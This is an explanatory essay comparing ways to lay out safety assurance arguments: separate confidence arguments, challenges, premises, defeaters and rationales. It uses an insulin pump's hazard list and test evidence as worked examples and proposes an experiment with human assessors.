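In its 2021 guidance, the SCSC recommends "three separate, but inter-connected arguments" about risk, confidence and conformance. The risk argument is the safety argument under a broader name that also suits properties such as security. It follows the 2011 rules about causal chains and claims about the system. The confidence argument may address only elements of the other two arguments. The conformance argument must not directly claim that the risk is low enough.

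The conformance argument is organized by the requirements of the standard rather than by hazards. SCSC's example uses DO-178B, an earlier edition of the guidelines for aircraft software, and explains why the developers believe that certain arithmetic errors will not occur while the program runs. Writing such an argument forces developers to show how they interpreted a vague requirement, so a reviewer can disagree.

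A good reason to keep conformance apart from risk is that a pump can meet every applicable standard and still injure a patient. SCSC stress that conformance alone never makes a compelling case. But many claims belong under two headings. The claim that a pump has a safety feature required by a standard concerns both conformance and risk, and the claim that the testers used a required test method concerns both conformance and confidence.

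The conformance argument refers to such claims instead of repeating them, so it works partly as an index to existing reasoning, arranged by requirement for the people who check compliance. A confidence argument is harder to use as an index because its claims about tools, reviewers and test records often appear nowhere else in the case.

The guidance also has a chapter on challenges, but it does not explain how they fit into the three-part division. It suggests that a side-argument can record the outcome of a review and present "a realistic view of overall confidence", which is also the purpose of the confidence argument. A team would look for challenges by applying a full set of guidewords, or standard prompts, to every part of the argument, which gives the search a definite end if the set is complete. SCSC concede that using challenges in assurance cases is fairly immature and that there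 are few public examples from real projects.

### Challenges first, confidence arguments second

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) gives an order for using the two tools. Hawkins, who was first author on the 2011 proposal, keeps its split between the safety and confidence arguments and calls it "inherent within our method". He also includes a third argument, the operational argument, which covers how people use and maintain the system. Operational claim points connect it to the safety argument, just as ACPs connect the confidence argument.

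The main change is when developers write a confidence argument. They write one level of the safety argument, then look for significant challenges to it. They decide how to answer each challenge and make the necessary changes before writing the next level. A confidence argument is one of five possible responses. They can also rebut the challenge, change the system or the safety argument, provide an operational argument, or arrange to monitor the system in use. The example is again an insulin pump, whose hazard log at first lists hypoglycaemia, hyperglycaemia and infection.

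| Challenge | Response | Where the result appears |
|---|---|---|
| The design document may not match the pump as manufactured | An argument about the document's authors, its review and its management | Confidence argument |
| Users may modify the pump | A rebuttal, because tests before release show that the pump is tamper-proof | Record of answered challenges |
| People may not use the pump as the guide describes | An argument about training and audits | Operational argument |
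| The hazard log may be incomplete | An argument about how the team identified hazards, and a process for reporting new ones | Confidence and operational arguments |
| Earlier pumps caused allergic reactions, which the log omits | A new entry in the log and a new hazard claim | Safety argument |

This order should reduce the boilerplate, because nobody has to fill in a template for a link that isn't seriously challenged. It also makes repairing the safety argument a normal response to doubt, as Jarzębowicz and Wardziński found in their review.

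This layout does not make doubts easier to classify. In 2011, Hawkins and colleagues put the possibility that a patient might alter the pump in the confidence argument. In 2025, Hawkins answered the same doubt with a rebuttal, outside both arguments. The rebuttal relies on the pump being tamper-proof. That is a property of the pump, so by the method's own rules it could have been a claim in the safety argument.

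The completeness of the hazard log stays in the confidence argument, despite Graydon's proposal to make it a goal. The fragment supporting it is based on a rigorous process, qualified people and thorough review. After the correction for allergic reactions, the log contains four hazards but still omits electric shock, which was among the five in the 2011 version. Hawkins intends the example to be simple, so the omission is not evidence of a fault in a real case. But it illustrates that everything such a fragment claims about the process could be true even when the log is missing a hazard. Checking the log against experience with earlier pumps, which is how the developers in the example learned of the allergic reactions, would be more likely to expose the gap.

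Hawkins wants to keep answered challenges because they show readers that the developers looked for weaknesses. Displaying them all would obscure the safety argument, so he suggests that a tool switch them on and off or provide them as a separate "view". His method therefore puts confidence arguments in distinct structures but answered challenges in a hidden layer of the argument they attack. His reason in both cases is to keep the core argument clear, and a hidden layer would do that for confidence arguments too.

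The developers look for challenges themselves, so they consider doubts while they can still change the design. But they may share blind spots, so Hawkins adds independent reviews at important stages of the project. He demonstrates the method only on the pump, and leaves trials on more complex systems, and by developers outside his own work, for later.

### Confidence calculated on the same diagram

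In their May 2026 paper, Herd and colleagues record confidence in the main argument's own diagram. Each link has a numerical warrant, and every goal, assumption and item of evidence has its own opinion. A black square, the usual symbol for an ACP, marks each link and represents its numbers. The numbers may come from a written justification, from data, or from a confidence argument behind an ACP, and the calculation is the same in each case. A separate confidence argument is therefore one optional way to defend an input to the calculation.

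They treat context much as Graydon does, assigning opinions only to elements that can be true or false. If an author attaches an assumption to a goal, the goal becomes a conditional claim, such as "the pump is adequately safe, given that the hazard list is complete". The author can carry the condition up to the top claim, where every reader will see it, or combine the opinions about the assumption and the goal into a single result without the condition. In the second case, the assumption counts as used, so that nobody lowers the confidence for it again further up.

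Removing the condition requires an opinion about the goal if the assumption is false. As an invented example, with ordinary probabilities in place of opinions, suppose the hazard list is complete with probability 0.9, and the pump is adequately safe with probability 0.95 if it is. If an incomplete list meant that the pump was certainly unsafe, the overall probability of adequate safety would be 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855. If the pump still had an even chance of being safe, because a missing hazard might turn out to be harmless, the result would be 0.855 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.905. For the supporting links in their example, Herd and colleagues make the more pessimistic choice and assign complete disbelief to a claim whose premise is false, which they describe as conservative.

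The example adapts the two-hazard diagram from 2011. With beliefs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 in its three items of evidence, and complete belief in its assumption, the top claim has a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21. One goal has no evidence, but this does not lower the result, because the method treats that goal as additional support for a claim that already has some. In Assurance 2.0, a claim that depended on that goal would be unsupported. An author who uses the numerical method therefore has to decide correctly whether a goal is necessary to the argument or optional.

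A reader can trace a low figure down the diagram to the link or evidence responsible for it. The reader still needs a written explanation of the doubt, for example that a design document is outdated or a group of users is untypical. Herd and colleagues let authors put that explanation in the diagram or in a separate argument. They also warn that the number of conditional opinions grows with the argument, so a large safety case would need many such explanations.

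## One doubt written in each layout

Each layout's designers chose examples that suit it, which makes the layouts hard to compare. Writing the same doubt in all of them is a fairer test. The doubt used here is that the insulin pump's hazard list omits a credible hazard, in this case a battery that can overheat and burn the patient.

The examples in this section all use the same invented hazard report as evidence. In it, a team of engineers and clinicians reports that they examined every function of the pump with a structured method, compared their results with incident reports about earlier pumps, and found five hazards. An obvious weakness is that incident reports about earlier pumps can't cover a hazard that only the new pump has.

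The five versions below are invented too, except for the wording of G8 and the standard phrases of the 2011 template.

### The five versions

At ACP.A2, the author fills in the template that Hawkins and colleagues adapt for context. The half about trustworthiness is enough, since a missing entry is a flaw in the list:

- Confidence in the trustworthiness of the hazard list is sufficient.
  - Credible support exists for the completeness of the list (evidence: the hazard report).
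  - The team has identified the assurance deficits in the list (nothing supports this yet).
  - The remaining deficits are acceptable (strategy: argue over each entry in a list of deficits).
    - The deficit "the incident reports cover only earlier pumps" is acceptable.
      - The new pump is unlikely to have an unlisted hazard of its own (evidence: the hazard report).

The template requires the author to replace the bare doubt with a specific gap in the team's knowledge. It also lets the author accept a deficit for a second reason, which is that the safety argument is insensitive to it. That reason is hard to use here, because nobody can show that the argument would still hold given a hazard that hasn't been identified.

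Graydon's version puts the completeness of the list among the premises:

- All credible hazards are adequately managed (G2).
  - The five existing claims about hazards.
  - Hazard log contains all credible hazards (G8; evidence: the hazard report).

The diagram doesn't state the doubt, but anyone who denies G8 is raising it. The diagram also doesn't show the weakness of the incident reports, which Graydon would deal with in a confidence fragment about the hazard report, because he keeps ACPs on evidence.

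In eliminative argumentation, the doubt is an undercutting defeater:

- Inference rule: if the design adequately mitigates the five hazards, the pump is adequately safe.
  - Undercutting defeater: unless a credible hazard is missing from the list.
    - Evidence: the hazard report, which names no other hazards.
      - Inference rule: if the report names no other hazards, there are none.
        - Undercutting defeater: unless the new pump has a hazard that earlier pumps did not have.

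The last defeater is still open, and the author has to answer it, accept it or leave it for the reviewer.

In Assurance 2.0, the step from the five hazards to the claim above has a side-claim:

- Side-claim: the list contains every credible hazard.
  - Substitution step.
    - Claim about what the team did: it examined every function of the pump and recorded five hazards.
      - Evidence incorporation step.
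        - The hazard report.
- Defeater against the side-claim: a credible hazard is missing from the list.
  - Substitution step, in which the claim about what the team did counts against the defeater.

This defeater only negates the side-claim, so the same evidence has to support the side-claim and rebut the defeater. A more useful defeater would be "the incident reports cover only earlier pumps". The author could attach it to the step between the team's work and the side-claim, where the reasoning is weakest.

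Finally, Jarzębowicz and Wardziński would put the answer under a rationale:

- Rationale: mitigating the five hazards makes this pump adequately safe for routine use, because it has no other credible hazards.
  - No credible hazard is missing from the list (evidence: the hazard report).

As in Graydon's version, the author writes down the answer but not the doubt.

### The comparison

The node counts in the table include every new box with text in it, with the hazard report counted once even where the author cites it twice. When the battery hazard is discovered, every layout needs a new entry in the list and a new claim about the battery. The fifth column shows what else has to change.

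| Layout | New nodes | What the main diagram shows | Does an open doubt block the top claim? | Other changes for a new hazard | What ends the chain of support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence fragment | 9 | A black square on the link to the list | Only if the reader follows it up | The deficits and the reasons for accepting them, in the other argument | Evidence that no reasonable observer would dispute, and a judgement that the remaining deficits are tolerable |
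| Premise G8 | 3 | The claim that the log is complete | Only if the reader notices, though the step above fails without G8 | The evidence for G8 | The hazard report and the reviewer's opinion of it |
| Undercutting defeater | 5 | The doubt, its answer and a doubt about the answer | No, but it lowers the score or level of confidence | The rule that mentions five hazards, and the answer to the defeater | A doubt that the author accepts or marks "assumed OK" |
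| Side-claim with defeater | 7 | The side-claim, and the doubt unless someone hides it | Yes, by rule | The status of the defeater and the evidence for the side-claim | A judgement that no credible doubt could change the decision |
| Rationale | 3 | The answer, unless someone hides it | Only if the reader notices | The rationale and its support | A judgement about how much confidence the step needs |

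The two shortest versions are short partly because they omit the weakness of the incident reports. Adding it under the rationale would take about one more claim. Graydon's version would need a confidence fragment about the hazard report, with six claims, a strategy and a list of deficits. That would bring the total to 11 nodes, more than in the fragment at ACP.A2. G8 therefore saves space only if nobody needs to record a doubt about its evidence.

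### What happens if nobody answers the doubt

Suppose the team hasn't finished the hazard report, so nothing yet supports the claim that the list is complete. The ACP rules in SCSC's 2021 GSN standard do not cover a confidence argument that fails or is unfinished. The top claim, the five hazard claims and the black square look the same whether the confidence argument is excellent, weak or empty.

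Hawkins and colleagues expect readers to reject an argument with an unjustified assertion, but nothing in the diagram enforces this.

The author could make the failure visible by adding a challenge to the link and crossing the link out. The challenge's effect depends on the team's chosen process. In SCSC's worked example, a challenge defeats its target as soon as someone draws it, but SCSC also allow a process in which the team must investigate first. Later in the example, a challenge defeats the strategy that connects a goal to the two goals below it. The experts judge that the upper goal is still true, so it stays in the diagram uncrossed, although nothing supports it any more. SCSC add that the authors would have to resolve this in the final version.

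G8 makes the gap easier to see. GSN has a symbol for a goal that still needs support, and a reader who finds it on G8 knows that one of the six premises for G2 has no backing. The reader still has to infer that G2 is not yet established, but this is easy because G2 does not follow from the five hazard claims alone.

Of the five layouts, only Assurance 2.0 has a rule that blocks the top claim. Bloomfield and colleagues call an argument "open" while it has an active defeater or an unsupported claim. A side-claim with nothing beneath it is unsupported, so the top claim is unsupported too, even if nobody has added a defeater.

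The team can lift the block without learning anything new about the pump. If it designates the side-claim as an assumption, the side-claim counts as true. If it accepts the defeater as a residual risk, the defeater counts as false. Both decisions need a written justification, but the automatic check does not assess the quality of the justification or the evidence. A claim about what the team did counts as true if the hazard report is present and nobody has attached a defeater, so a careless report would pass until someone objected to it. The rule is therefore good at preventing people from forgetting a recorded doubt, but it does not test their answer.

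Jarzębowicz and Wardziński use software that rates each part of an argument using Dempster–Shafer theory, which distinguishes lack of knowledge from disbelief. They prefer these ratings to a choice between true and false. An unanswered doubt could lower the rating, but they set no level below which the top claim fails.

### What happens when the new hazard turns up

A laboratory now finds that the battery can overheat. This sixth hazard is easy to add to the argument, but its discovery also shows that the hazard report missed something, so a seventh may be missing too. A good layout would lead the author to reconsider the report.

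G8 does this poorly. Its wording doesn't include the number of hazards, so an author can add a claim about the battery without changing G8 or its evidence. The result looks complete, although the evidence for G8 is still the report that has just proved unreliable.

The rationale and the inference rule both mention five hazards, so the author has to edit them and will probably reread the material beneath. This advantage depends on the wording, because a rule about "every hazard on the list" would need no editing and would be as easy to overlook as G8.

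In the separate layout, the discovery contradicts the claim that the new pump is unlikely to have an unlisted hazard of its own. That should make the author reconsider the report, but the claim is in the confidence argument, so an author who updates only the safety argument won't see it.

When the defeater in the Assurance 2.0 version turns out to be justified, the team adds a claim about the battery and marks the defeater as addressed. The side-claim then counts as true again because of the same hazard report, and the top claim is no longer blocked. To prevent this, somebody has to attach a new defeater to the step that relies on the report. More generally, Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that doubt can spread down an argument as well as up, and that no calculation can determine which parts a team should revise.

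In every version, the chain of support ends with the hazard report and someone's decision that it is good enough. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that confidence may be less than total even when a case meets the standard of indefeasibility, because the case may rest on hazard analysis, "which can never be declared perfect".

### Testing the wrong software version

The separate layout does better with a doubt about evidence. Suppose a test report supports the claim that the pump never exceeds the permitted dose, but the testers may have used a different software version from the one in the pumps on sale. The evidence against this doubt is a release record showing that the two version numbers match.

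Only four layouts need comparing this time, because Graydon would use a confidence fragment here too. The fragment again needs nine nodes. An undermining defeater needs as few as two, the doubt and the release record, if nobody questions the record. An Assurance 2.0 side-claim with its evidence steps needs five, and a rationale with one claim needs three.

The separate layout has the most nodes, but almost all of them are outside the main diagram, which matters when there are many reports. Hawkins and colleagues list the wrong version as one of six ways testing can mislead. If a pump's safety case cites 40 test reports and records all six doubts about each, it has 240 doubts. Putting them in the main diagram would make the argument about insulin hard to find. With ACPs, the diagram has 40 black squares, one for each report, and one fragment about version control can serve all the reports.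 Other layouts can also share support or hide material, but the separate layout keeps the main diagram short without relying on software.

A reader who sees only the safety argument also misses less than in the previous example, because this doubt is about the reasons for belief, not the ways the pump can hurt someone.

The template itself fits this doubt better. Suppose the testers did use an earlier version, and the only later change was to the colour of the display. The author can then argue that the difference does not affect the safety claim, and compare the two versions to support this. This reason for accepting a deficit was very hard to use when the doubt was about an unnamed hazard.

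In the layouts that record doubts in the main argument, the author needs to take some care over where each doubt goes. SCSC warn that it is easy to challenge an item of evidence that is valid in itself when the real problem is how the argument uses it. If a report covers the wrong version, for example, every result in it may still be correct, so the author should cross out the link between the report and the claim rather than the report itself. In slides about static analysis, Goodenough similarly separates defects in the method that produced the evidence from defects in configuration management, the tracking of versions.

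Assurance 2.0 has no settled place for this kind of doubt. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that reasoning about the adequacy of test tools, for example, could go in a side-claim or in a further step of the argument, but say more practical experience is needed before they can recommend one over the other.

The separate layout is still weaker if the doubt is justified. Suppose the laboratory used the wrong version for all 40 reports. In the integrated layout, if the 40 side-claims rest on a single claim about version control, one defeater against it leaves all 40 and the top claim unsupported. With ACPs, somebody has to find every report that relies on the shared fragment and work out what each failure means for the pump.

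### Do reviewers find more flaws in one layout?

These examples show where each layout puts a doubt, but not whether reviewers notice it. A brief search found no study that gave reviewers the same safety case in different layouts and compared the flaws they found, the time they took or how well they understood the case.

*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) describes the closest experiment, which concerns the people who write safety cases and tests whether the notation for a safety argument influences its structure. Hobbs was concerned that writing a case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible. But even if notation does influence structure, that would not show which structure helps a reviewer notice a missing hazard.

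A more suggestive result comes from BlackBerry QNX, which found more than 20 previously unnoticed problems when it applied eliminative argumentation to its operating system. Auditors had accepted all six of the company's earlier cases for the product, so this is a good reason to take the method seriously.

It's much weaker evidence about layouts. The company compared its new work with its own earlier work, so the engineers who used the new method had six previous cases to learn from. Nobody gave a second team the same time to look for problems with GSN. The company does not report that the earlier cases included separate confidence arguments. The new method also included an instruction to look for reasons why the claims might be false, which might have worked just as well in another layout.

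Research on calculating confidence has a similar gap. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) lists an empirical assessment for only two of the 12 techniques it examines. Proponents usually present one example in which their technique gives a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway object that one example can't show that a technique will work elsewhere, and they call for controlled experiments or historical studies. The pump is also a single example, so its node counts can reveal a weakness in a layout but can't establish that one layout is better for reviewers.

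### An experiment that could settle the matter

A useful experiment would randomly assign experienced assessors to one of three layouts of the same pump case: a separate confidence argument with ACPs, a single argument with side-claims and defeaters, or a mixture that states completeness claims as premises and puts doubts about evidence behind ACPs. All three versions would contain the same claims, doubts and evidence, and differ only in arrangement. A supporter of each layout would check that its version was well written, and all assessors would receive the same amount of training.

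Someone with no stake in the result would plant ten flaws in the case. Some flaws would concern the pump and its dangers, such as a missing hazard, a missing delivery mode or a definition of routine use that excludes hospitals. Others would concern the evidence, such as tests of the wrong version or three lines of evidence that share an unchecked dose table. The researchers would record how many flaws each assessor found, how many false alarms they raised and how long they took. They would also ask each assessor to explain why the manufacturer believes the pump is safe and to say whether they would approve it.

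The number of assessors depends on how large a difference matters. Suppose assessors find half the flaws with one layout and 65 per cent with another, and individual results vary with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a comparison of two groups needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.20² / 0.15² ≈ 28

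assessors in each, or 84 for all three layouts. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points would take about 63 in each group, or 189 in total. These figures make no allowance for comparing several pairs of layouts, which would raise them further. Assessors with the right experience are scarce, so researchers might have each person review two different systems in two different layouts, and vary the order.

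Two additions would test claims that the main experiment can't. In the first, pairs of assessors would divide a case between them, as in Graydon's story about the hazard list that neither reviewer checks. The researchers would count the flaws that both missed because each thought the other was responsible. In the second, engineers would learn about the battery hazard and update the case. The researchers would check whether the engineers had reconsidered the hazard report or only added a sixth claim.

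Critics of separation would gain most support if assessors using the separate layout missed more of the flaws about the pump and its dangers. Defenders would gain most if those assessors understood the safety argument better and found at least as many flaws of both kinds. In either case, the flaws would be planted ones, which may be easier to find than real ones, and the assessors would have spent only hours on a case that a regulator might study for months.
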